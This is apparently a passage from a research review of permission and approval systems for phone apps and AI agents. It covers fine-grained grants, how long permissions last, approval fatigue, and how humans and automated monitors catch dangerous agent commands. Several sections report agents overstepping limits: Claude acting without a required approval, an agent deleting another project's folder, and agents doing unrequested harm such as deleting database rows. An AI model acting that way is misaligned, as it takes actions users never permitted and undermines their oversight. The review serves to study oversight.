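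Three aims recurred: twelve systems tried to reduce the user's effort, eleven used formally defined rules, and twelve had deterministic enforcement, so the same call and permissions always gave the same answer. Michael and Roesner concluded that no system fully achieved all three. The aims conflict. Users can easily state permissions in ordinary language, but a model usually has to interpret them, and its interpretation is uncertain. Formal rules avoid that uncertainty, but someone has to write them.

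The conclusion is probably a little too strong. Michael and Roesner themselves list one system, FORGE, under all three aims. The current version of Progent also comes close, since a model writes the rules and ordinary code enforces them, but the survey classified it by the rules that users can write themselves. AC4A's classification also depends on definitions. Michael and Roesner did not count its enforcement as deterministic because a developer's functions could call a language model, although the functions Sharma and Grossman published are ordinary code.

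Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The units of permission differed even among OpenAI's products. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offered optional automated review, but the setting applied to every tool in a session.

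The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval", and its record marked the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The review that exempted the call from approval was undisclosed, and users could turn it off only by blocking the tool. An unwanted draft does little harm, but users could not know which other actions Claude might approve by itself.

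Revoking access was also difficult. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, offered no way to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again when reopened. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the only ways to revoke it permanently were to change the computer's own settings, where available, or uninstall the app. Only 6 of the 21 research systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and 2 of those 6 allowed it only between sessions.

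### The cost of finer grants

Finer permissions require more work from developers. For AC4A, every application needs a resource tree, a list of actions and the two functions that check calls. Web pages also need configuration files. Sharma and Grossman wrote one for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. They consider this upkeep the biggest practical limitation of their system.

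Fine-grained grants can also overlap, which makes them hard to revoke. If the user has already granted read access to 2026, AC4A flags a new grant for October 2026 as redundant. But if the user grants October first and then all of 2026, AC4A keeps both. Either grant alone still allows access to October, so the user has to find and remove both to revoke it.

MiniScope can cause the same problem. In the calendar example, the user might approve scopes a and b first and ask the assistant to add the flight later. MiniScope keeps existing permissions when it solves for the new request, so the assistant ends up with a, b and d. If the user then revokes d to end the assistant's access to events, scope a still lets it read all of them.

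Tasks also fail more often because the agent lacks access. Sharma and Grossman's agent needed four grants to book one flight: to read the calendar for June, to read flight information, to book flight DL 1847, and to read the credit card. The booking grant covered only that flight, so if it had sold out, the agent would have had to ask again. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of such systems should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. There is little such evidence so far. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game and a flight booking, but did not measure how often it blocked legitimate work or how much effort it took to use.

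A user tired of refusals can switch AC4A to "YOLO" mode, where a language model grants whatever permission a blocked call needs and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a log of what happened. An account-wide read-only scope would give more protection, because it would stop the agent from deleting events.

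## Asking once, every time or only while in use

How long a permission lasts is a separate choice from how much it covers. The main options on phones differ in when the user decides and when the permission ends.

| Option | When the user decides | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| At installation | Before the app first runs | When the user removes the app |
| On first use | When the app first needs the resource | When the user revokes it in the settings |
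| Every time | At each access | After that access |
| Once only | When the app asks | Soon after the user leaves the app |
| While in use | When the app asks | It pauses whenever the app is out of use |
| Expiry after disuse | When the app first needs the resource | After several months without use |

Permissions that expire sooner require an app to ask the user more often, but longer ones let it rely on an old answer in circumstances the user never considered. How much that matters depends on what apps do after the user has said yes.

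### What apps do with a lasting permission

In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) modified Android 4.1 to log every app request for a permission-protected resource, along with whether the app was visible and whether the screen was on. They recruited people through a Craigslist advertisement that did not mention privacy, moved each person's SIM card and apps to a phone with the modified system, and asked them to use it normally. Thirty-six people did so for a week.

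The phones logged 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75.1% of cases the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. Many of these hidden requests were harmless, such as the checks on whether the phone was online, which numbered about 31,000 per person per day. But hidden apps also requested the phone's precise location more than 5,000 times a day. Android displayed an icon when an app used GPS, but the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests because apps usually worked out the location from mobile masts or nearby Wi-Fi networks.

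A phone could not ask the user every time an app uses a permission. Even if it asked only when an app was about to send a text message or obtain the user's location, messages or browsing history, it would ask about 5,100 times a day, or once every 17 seconds. Wijesekera and colleagues thought that asking only on first use was not enough either. A user might share a location while looking at a map and be surprised that the app still collects it when the phone is in a pocket.

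To learn which requests people minded, the researchers had the phones take screenshots at random moments when apps used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, each participant looked at 10 to 15 of these screenshots and guessed what the app had been accessing. They then learned the answer and said whether they would have blocked the access.

Participants wanted to block 149 of the 423 requests, or 35%, and 30 of the 36 people wanted to block at least one. In about half of the 149 cases, they thought the app didn't need the data. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said. In about a third, they considered the data too private to share.

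The answers also depended on whether the app was visible. Participants wanted to block 29% of requests from visible apps and 43% of requests from background apps. This fits contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is acceptable when it follows the norms of its setting. Participants also wanted to block about half of 250 requests that apps made while the screen was off, but the difference from the 35% was not statistically significant.

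The 35% applies only to the sensitive permissions, not to all 27 million requests, and it probably overstates what people would refuse in practice. No app stopped working when participants blocked a request in the interview. Wijesekera and colleagues cite an earlier system that let users withhold or falsify data, which broke features in a third of the apps its developers tested. The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have misjudged what an app needed. The evidence that visibility matters is stronger, since blocking had no consequences for either kind of request.

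### How often the first answer still holds

Android 6 and iOS ask on first use, which means they ask once for each pair of app and permission, then reuse the answer. To test how often the reused answer is still what the user wants, researchers need several answers from the same person about the same app. For *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues collected such answers from 131 people, who used phones with another modified version of Android for an average of 32 days.

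About once a day, the phone picked a sensitive request that an app had just made and showed a prompt asking whether the user would have allowed it. It could do this up to three times for the same app and permission while the app was visible, and up to three times while it was not. The answers had no effect on the apps. Participants answered 4,224 prompts and said they would have denied 60% of the requests.

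The researchers then simulated different ways of asking. For each one, they treated a person's first answer as a rule and checked how often the person's later answers agreed with it. The table gives the median across participants. "Visibility" means whether the app making the request was visible at the time.

| When the system asks | Later answers that matched, all users | Later answers that matched, users with mixed answers | Prompts per person |
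|---|---|---|---|
| At installation, then allows everything | 25.0% | 44.1% | 0 |
| Once per visibility | 81.5% | 52.3% | 2.0 |
| Once per permission | 82.1% | 58.0% | 3.8 |
| Once per permission and visibility | 78.0% | 58.7% | 6.4 |
| Once per app | 83.3% | 64.3% | 9.1 |
| Once per app and visibility | 84.2% | 63.4% | 12.2 |
| Once per app and permission (Android 6) | 84.6% | 64.5% | 12.3 |
| Once per app, permission and visibility | 83.3% | 64.3% | 15.8 |
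| Once per permission, visibility and app in the foreground | 84.6% | 66.7% | 16.9 |

Installation-time permissions did badly because they allow every request, while participants wanted to deny most of them. Asking on first use did much better, with about 12 prompts in a month.

Asking for permission in finer detail seems to add little. A system that asked once per permission, and applied the answer to every app on the phone, would match the typical user's wishes 82.1% of the time with fewer than four prompts. Asking separately for each app would triple the number of prompts and raise the match rate by 2.5 percentage points.

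But these medians combine two very different groups. Just over half the participants, whom Wijesekera and colleagues call "Defaulters", denied either less than 10% or more than 90% of requests, so almost any first answer predicted the rest. Some may have firm views about privacy, and others may have pressed the same button each day to clear the question, but the study's data can't separate the two. The other 47%, the "Contextuals", gave mixed answers. For them, asking about each app raised the match from 58.0% to 64.5%, so the reused answer was still wrong more than a third of the time.

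The row for Android 6 shows how a user's first answer can be wrong for later requests. A user might give an app their location to use a feature that needs it. The app can then use the same permission to target advertising, and the system does not ask again because the app and the permission are the same. The opposite error occurs when someone refuses a request that looks pointless and later wants the feature. For the typical participant, the system would have allowed an unwanted request 6.6% of the time and blocked a wanted one 5.0% of the time.

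An app's first request can also reveal less than its later ones. In the 2015 data, 79% of first requests revealed nothing sensitive. For example, an app might only check which location services the phone has. Android 6 would ask the user at that point and reuse the answer later, when the app collected the location. The simulation left out requests that revealed nothing sensitive, so the researchers regard their figures for asking on first use as an upper limit.

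Asking again when an app was no longer visible did not help, even though visibility affected people's answers in both studies. Other circumstances evidently mattered too, and a rule that covered them all would need far more prompts, so the researchers instead trained a program to predict each answer from its context.

### Answers that have consequences

In both experiments, people said what they would have wanted, but no app lost access. Two later studies recorded decisions in Android's own permission dialogs, where a refusal takes effect. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. The participants denied 16% of requests. In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) followed 1,719 people in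 ten countries and regions for 30 days. Those participants denied requests 16.7% of the time, across about 36,000 decisions.

The true refusal rate is probably a little higher, because some apps first ask in their own window and never open Android's dialog if the user declines. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals among the English-language messages they checked, and counting them would raise the rate to about 18%.

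That is still far below the 35% and 60% in the earlier experiments. One reason is that a real refusal can leave the user without a feature. In Bonné and colleagues' study, people often denied a permission because they expected the app to work without it.

The requests also differed. An app usually opens the dialog while it is on screen, often just after the user has tapped something. The earlier experiments included requests from hidden apps, and in the 2017 study more than half the questions concerned lists of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which few people would expect an app to read. Cao and colleagues found that expectation also matters at real prompts, where people denied 12.2% of the requests they expected and 26.9% of those they did not. A first-use prompt therefore tends to appear when access looks most reasonable, and a yes at that moment is weak evidence of what the user would say later.

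Participants in Bonné and colleagues' study were comfortable with 90% of their choices immediately after granting a permission. At the end of the six weeks, the researchers asked them how they would feel if apps had certain data, which those apps could already access. Participants were "not at all comfortable" in 29% of cases. The difference may reflect regret, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the final questions included apps from before the study and described hypothetical access to particular data, such as pictures, instead of naming the permission.

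People often treat a refusal as provisional. In the same study, one reason people gave for 40% of their denials was that they could grant the permission later. But they make few decisions outside the dialogs. The settings menu accounted for 5% of the decisions that Bonné and colleagues recorded and 8% of those in Cao and colleagues' larger study. In the larger study, 40% of the settings decisions withdrew an earlier permission. That is about 3% of all decisions, so a permission that lasts until the user revokes it will usually last a long time.

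### Permissions that end without the user

Many people would grant a permission only temporarily if they could. Cao and colleagues asked participants who had granted a permission whether they would rather have granted it temporarily, and 24% of the time the answer was yes. Only 36% of these people were comfortable with their decision, compared with 53% of those who did not want a temporary permission.

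Android 10 introduced an option to share location with an app only while it is in use, which iOS 13 also offered. Google reported on the Android Developers Blog (2020) that users chose this option more than half the time. In Cao and colleagues' study, participants with Android 10 chose it for two thirds of the location permissions they granted. They denied 17% of location requests, so they chose it in about 55% of all their location decisions, which is consistent with Google's figure.

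People with older versions of Android, who could only allow or deny, refused 15% of location requests. The similar rates suggest that people mostly chose the new option instead of full access, rather than instead of refusing, and so granted less access without an extra prompt. However, only about 11% of the participants had Android 10, and owners of newer phones may differ in other ways.

The restriction would have affected about 80% of the location requests in the 2015 study, which came from apps the user could not see. It would also have blocked requests that people wanted. Participants in that study would have allowed 57% of the background requests they saw in screenshots, and a weather app that stops updating in the background is a nuisance to someone who relies on it.

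Android 11 added a shorter option, "Only this time", to the dialog that appears when an app requests location, microphone or camera access, according to Android Developers. This one-time permission ends when the app moves into the background. Apple's location button also grants one-time access, sharing a position for one session after a tap.

There is little evidence on how often people use one-time permissions. Prange and colleagues looked for them among 66 participants with Android 11 or 12 and found none. But their app checked permissions only every two hours, so it would have missed nearly every permission that began and ended between two checks.

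Expiry after disuse removes the many permissions that people have forgotten and are therefore unlikely to revoke themselves. Prange and colleagues' participants had an average of 99 apps and 304 granted permissions. When the researchers asked whether an app had a permission that it did have, participants answered correctly 49% of the time, wrongly said no 21% of the time, and didn't know in the remaining cases.

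Since Android 11, the system has reset the permissions of apps that go unused for several months, but this explains few of the revocations that Prange and colleagues observed. Of 808 revocations on phones with the feature, only 32 affected apps that their owners had not opened during the two-week study, so the system made at most 4% of them. Automatic resets therefore also seem slow to take effect, and an app that someone opens once a month may keep its permissions indefinitely.

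### Reusing an approval given to an agent

Agents commonly offer to allow a call once, allow similar calls for the rest of the session, or stop asking. They have no close equivalent of "while in use", because an agent does most of its work when the user is not watching. A session comes closest, but it may not end when the user thinks it does. For example, a Claude Cowork session could reuse its old folder permissions when the user reopened it.

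"Don't ask again" carries more risk with an agent than with an app. On a phone, the reused answer applies to the same resource, even if circumstances have changed, but an agent can use the same tool on a different resource in every call. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent answering a customer's enquiry. The agent searches the sales folder for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "Always Allow" for the search tool. Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's entire home folder without a prompt.

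Some products let the user restrict a standing approval to one project. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, such a rule applies only while the agent is working in that project's folder. The rule doesn't limit what the approved tool can reach, so the agent could still search the home folder from inside the project without asking.

Li and colleagues built a system called Conleash that reuses an approval only within certain limits. It describes each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting. A new call *c* falls within an earlier approval *a* only if all of these conditions hold:

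- source(*c*) ≤ source(*a*)
- destination(*c*) ≤ destination(*a*)
- sensitivity(*c*) ⊆ sensitivity(*a*)
- effects(*c*) ⊆ effects(*a*)

For locations, the symbol ≤ means "the same as or inside", as a file is inside its folder and the folder is inside the computer's disk. The symbol ⊆ means that the approval includes every label on the new call.

Suppose the user has allowed the agent to read ordinary files in the sales folder. The agent can then read another price list there without asking. Deleting the list would fail the condition on effects, searching the home folder would fail the condition on the source, and uploading the list to a website would fail the condition on the destination. In each of these three cases, Conleash asks the user for approval and lets them choose how far it extends, such as to one file, its folder or a larger folder. That choice becomes a new rule.

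Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending outsiders any file that isn't in the project folder, and no later approval overrides them. Conleash tracks sensitive data through successive calls, so if the agent compresses a private file, Conleash treats the archive as private too and blocks the agent from emailing it.

A language model assigns the labels to each call, and ordinary code then compares them with the rules. The comparison takes 8.2 milliseconds, but the labelling takes 4.7 seconds unless the system has prepared or stored the labels in advance. The same labels always produce the same decision, but if the model mislabels a call, Conleash may ask the user needlessly or allow a call it should have stopped.

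To test Conleash on real work, Li and colleagues replayed 50 sessions in which six software developers had used an agent. Of the 1,435 tool calls, they marked 291 as going beyond what the developer had previously approved. In one session, an agent working on one project had deleted a folder belonging to another. "Always Allow" let all 291 calls through because it never checks a call's details. Conleash caught 278 of them.

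The comparison is less decisive than it looks because the researchers identified the 291 calls using Conleash's own definition of a limit. The test therefore measured how accurately the software applies that definition, and the developers might have been happy to allow many of the calls. Each catch also produces a prompt, and 278 prompts over 50 sessions is between five and six per session.

In a small experiment, 16 people carried out tasks with Conleash, which offers narrower lasting approvals, and with an ordinary "Allow", "Deny" or "Always Allow" prompt. They chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt, and 15 of the 16 preferred Conleash. With Conleash, 41.9% of the agent's calls went ahead without a question because an existing approval covered them. People may be more willing to give a lasting approval when it covers less. If so,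 a system could ask less often without giving the agent full use of a tool. But Conleash also offered several kinds of lasting approval instead of one, and that alone could have led people to choose lasting approval more often.

The participants wrote 48 prohibitions, and Conleash enforced 45 of them. It could not interpret the vaguest ones, such as "don't touch my photos". In a separate test it also failed to enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to calendar events, because its rules could not distinguish a company's own email addresses from others.

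Conleash's rules also cannot express a time limit such as "allow for today". Conleash could restrict the Lisbon assistant to paying one airline, but the approval would still be valid after the user had the ticket. The approval would need an expiry date as well, like those AP2 recommends for purchases.

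## What people approve when agents ask

Even a system that reuses approvals carefully, such as Conleash, prompts the user to decide on some calls. These prompts protect the user only if the user notices and refuses bad requests.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to answer permission prompts less carefully as they accumulate. It leads people to approve things they should refuse, but they may also do so because they don't understand the request or don't expect anything to go wrong. Showing fewer prompts reduces fatigue, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell what a command does.

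### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users of Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, approved 97.1% of its requests during one week of sessions in its command-line version, according to Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026). Kiro asked before 15.8% of its tool calls that week.

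Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions that week started with every tool set as trusted. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, 62% of users had either switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly.

About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version (49.5%) had also written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. Such a rule can be narrow, such as one that covers only a program that formats code. But Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow every command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it, so a rule that allows all Python commands allows nearly everything. The article is unclear about whether these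 are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users who have given Claude Code almost free use of their computer could be about half or about a quarter.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

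### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. That may be true, but most requests are probably harmless, so users who read each prompt carefully could also approve nearly all of them.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and the user would want to refuse 10 of them. A careful user refuses 9 of the 10, along with 21 harmless requests that looked odd. A careless user refuses 30 requests at random, which on average catches about one bad request in every 3,000 reviewed. Both users approve 97% of the requests, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

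Automated reviewers, which don't get tired, approve about as much as people do. When Amazon's staff tried a feature in which a second model reviews actions that no rule covers, the model allowed roughly 97% of them, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that the company's employees had approved themselves. This suggests that a perfectly attentive person would also have approved nearly all of these requests. It doesn't prove that the requests were safe, because the models make mistakes too.

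Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests, which shows that they do push back on some things. But even a user who read everything with equal care would probably reject more plans than commands. A plan sets out a whole piece of work in ordinary language, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes, while a single command is a small step in work the user has already requested.

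### What developers say about their own care

Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention, because respondents report how they read the prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer; 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to overstate their diligence. One interviewee said that reviewing every request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

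The same people check some requests more carefully than others. About three quarters (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all were more comfortable with read-only access. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete a computer's entire C drive, now asks the agent for its reasons and prefers to do any deletion by hand. If people do save their attention for risky requests, a high overall approval rate matters less, provided they can recognise which requests are risky.

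A larger survey casts doubt on how far this selective care goes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often do so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

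Developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful about approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Even if its code is flawless, an agent can do damage through its actions, for example by uploading a password file.

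Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

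Developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to sensitive files or personal data, or changes to live systems. These developers may simply be more careful, or, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest, a list of changes may give people something concrete to check.

Some people who switch off approval prompts still supervise the agent by interrupting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more autonomy. According to usage records that Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often.

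### Requests that people cannot judge

Even users who read a prompt may not learn enough from it to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough (a few reports involved both). Agents typically show the command and leave the user to work out what it will do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

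*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of commands that read stored passwords and other files outside the task.

Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which 64.7% approved. It runs a script stored in the project, and in the game the script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt. Three threats used familiar script names in this way, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other commands that sent data out or ran hostile code.

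Players also refused safe commands. They blocked the deletion of a folder of temporary build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A high catch rate can therefore reflect general suspicion.

### One dangerous command among many

To measure how often people catch a bad request during ordinary work, Anthropic had a research vendor plant one. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

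The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks each action before it runs. The second model blocked 937, or 89%. The table, calculated from Anthropic's totals, shows how the testers' refusals and the model's blocks overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
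| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so blocking a command whenever either the testers or auto mode objected would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, and Anthropic has written elsewhere that users pay less attention to each approval as they see more. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was random.

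Fatigue also explains only part of the failure, since even testers who saw the command early, before many prompts had built up, approved it about 83% of the time. Most of the misses must therefore have another cause, such as not paying attention from the start, trouble reading commands, or confidence that nothing in a test could go badly wrong.

That last possibility is the main reason to doubt that people do this badly at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they lost nothing if a command wiped the test environment. Someone with two years of research on the disk might read more closely. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

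Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result when it announced auto mode as the default on most of its plans. The comparison leaves out safe commands that a reviewer blocked by mistake, so it can't show which reviewer was better overall. The average also hides differences between people. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully.

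Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety checks had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. In 6.3% of those sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for their riskiest work, so the difference could be due to the type of work as much as the method of approval.

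### Rules about consequences

People who don't code will also answer these prompts. Yan's experiment, run in August 2026, tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. It also tested permissions based on consequence categories, which group actions by what they do to the user instead of by tool. For example, a rule about spending money covers a taxi, an insurance policy and a lounge pass, whichever tools the agent uses to buy them.

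Yan used four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. People with standing rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category before the agent began.

Everyone then supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted out an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The user's requests called for 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a 35-dollar ride. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget. One group approved or denied every action, a second had automated review, and the third had standing rules.

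| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Automated review in this study worked quite differently from Claude Code's auto mode. Before the study, a model sorted the actions into eight that could run without a question and ten that went to the participant. All seven cases of overreach were among the ten, so the model flagged every one but blocked none. The 53.9% is the share of those cases that people refused when asked.

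The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that ruled on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

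Participants left most decisions until the agent tried to act, setting 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of these. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

Broad categories explain some of this caution. A person who wants the taxi but not the lounge pass cannot sensibly choose "allow" or "never" for all spending. But in the private information category, both actions were overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task, yet only 10 of the 35 chose it and 23 chose "ask". Keeping the choice open was reasonable, because they could not know what would come up that day.

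People's responses to the prompts are harder to explain. The table shows how often they approved each case of overreach.

| Overreach | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
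| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People with standing rules approved each of the seven more often than people who decided on every action. If they had refused prompts as often as that group, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach in total, slightly more than that group did. Their protection was weaker almost entirely because of how they answered prompts, rather than the rules themselves.

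Part of the difference comes from who saw the prompts. People who felt strongly about their messages could choose "never", which kept them out of the last column. But this cannot explain the whole difference. For the public post, 31 of the 35 had chosen "ask", and 15 of them approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would be 43%, about twice the rate in the group that decided on every action. Perhaps people who have set a rule feel they have already taken precautions, but participants were not asked for their reasons.

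Before the simulated day, participants also answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a person had answered "never" to an action that later appeared as a prompt, and they approved it in 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating developers' repeated approvals as a stable preference, since those approvals may reflect fatigue. A system that learns its rules from what people click could therefore learn to allow actions they don't want.

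Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was small. In the original random sample, which had only 16 people with standing rules, the gap was larger, with standing rules 25 points below approval of every action, so the later recruits did not create the result. The study simulated a day with no real money or messages, so it may still be a poor guide to how people would treat their own money and messages.

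A real system would also need to sort tools into categories. Yan built a program in which a language model reads each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, then assigns labels. On 100 tools it had not seen, its labels exactly matched those of human annotators 69% of the time, and it got the main action right 90% of the time. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

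When the program instead sent its least certain cases to the user, only 11% went through without review, but it also prompted the user about more of the harmless tools. Yan deliberately included difficult tools, so the program might make fewer errors on ordinary ones. But the test included no tools with deceptive descriptions, and those could cause more errors. These errors did not affect the experiment on people, because Yan had set the category of each action by hand.

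### Why people caught 60% in one study and 14% in another

People who ruled on every action in Yan's study blocked about 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If anything, the danger should have been easier to spot in Anthropic's study, because some of the overreach in Yan's was harmless. Most people were happy to allow the call to the airport, and excluding it raises the 60% to about 68%. No experiment has varied the likely causes of the gap one at a time, so any explanation is an interpretation. Wauters's game helps explain the gap because it resembles each of the other studies in some respects.

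| | Yan, approval of every action | Wauters | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 7 of 18 (39%) | About 34% | One per session |
| Form of the request | Plain description | Command | Command |
| The person's main job | Supervising the assistant | Spotting threats | Coding |
| Bad requests refused | 59.6% | 66.3% | 13.6% |

The rarity of bad requests probably explains part of the gap. For a tester who had already answered 50 prompts, the bad request was one in 51, or about 2%. Psychologists have studied how rarity affects detection in tasks such as searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people missed about 10% of targets when these were common and 30 to 40% when they were rare. People could still see the rare targets about as well, but they wanted more evidence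 before reporting one.

That comparison has limits. The effect is usually stronger when people learn after each answer whether they were right, and in several studies it disappeared without such feedback. Someone approving commands gets only weak feedback, from seeing that nothing breaks after each approval. A rise in misses to 40% would also be well below the 86% in Anthropic's experiment.

Session length probably isn't the main reason Yan's results differ from Anthropic's. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts in under two and a half minutes, so they had little time to tire. But Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even early on. If fatigue were the main cause, their early results should have been much closer to Yan's.

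What people approve may depend most on their main job. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, and had just asked them about uninvited purchases, deletions and public posts. The players in Wauters's game knew that some commands were threats. Anthropic's testers had code to finish, and the prompts interrupted that work. The form of the request seems to matter less, since Wauters's players caught two thirds of the threats despite reading commands under time pressure. But those players may have known more about commands than the average tester.

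Like the testers, most people who use an agent have other work to do and few bad requests to find, so 60% is probably too optimistic for them. The true figure could still be well above 13.6% for people protecting their own files and money.

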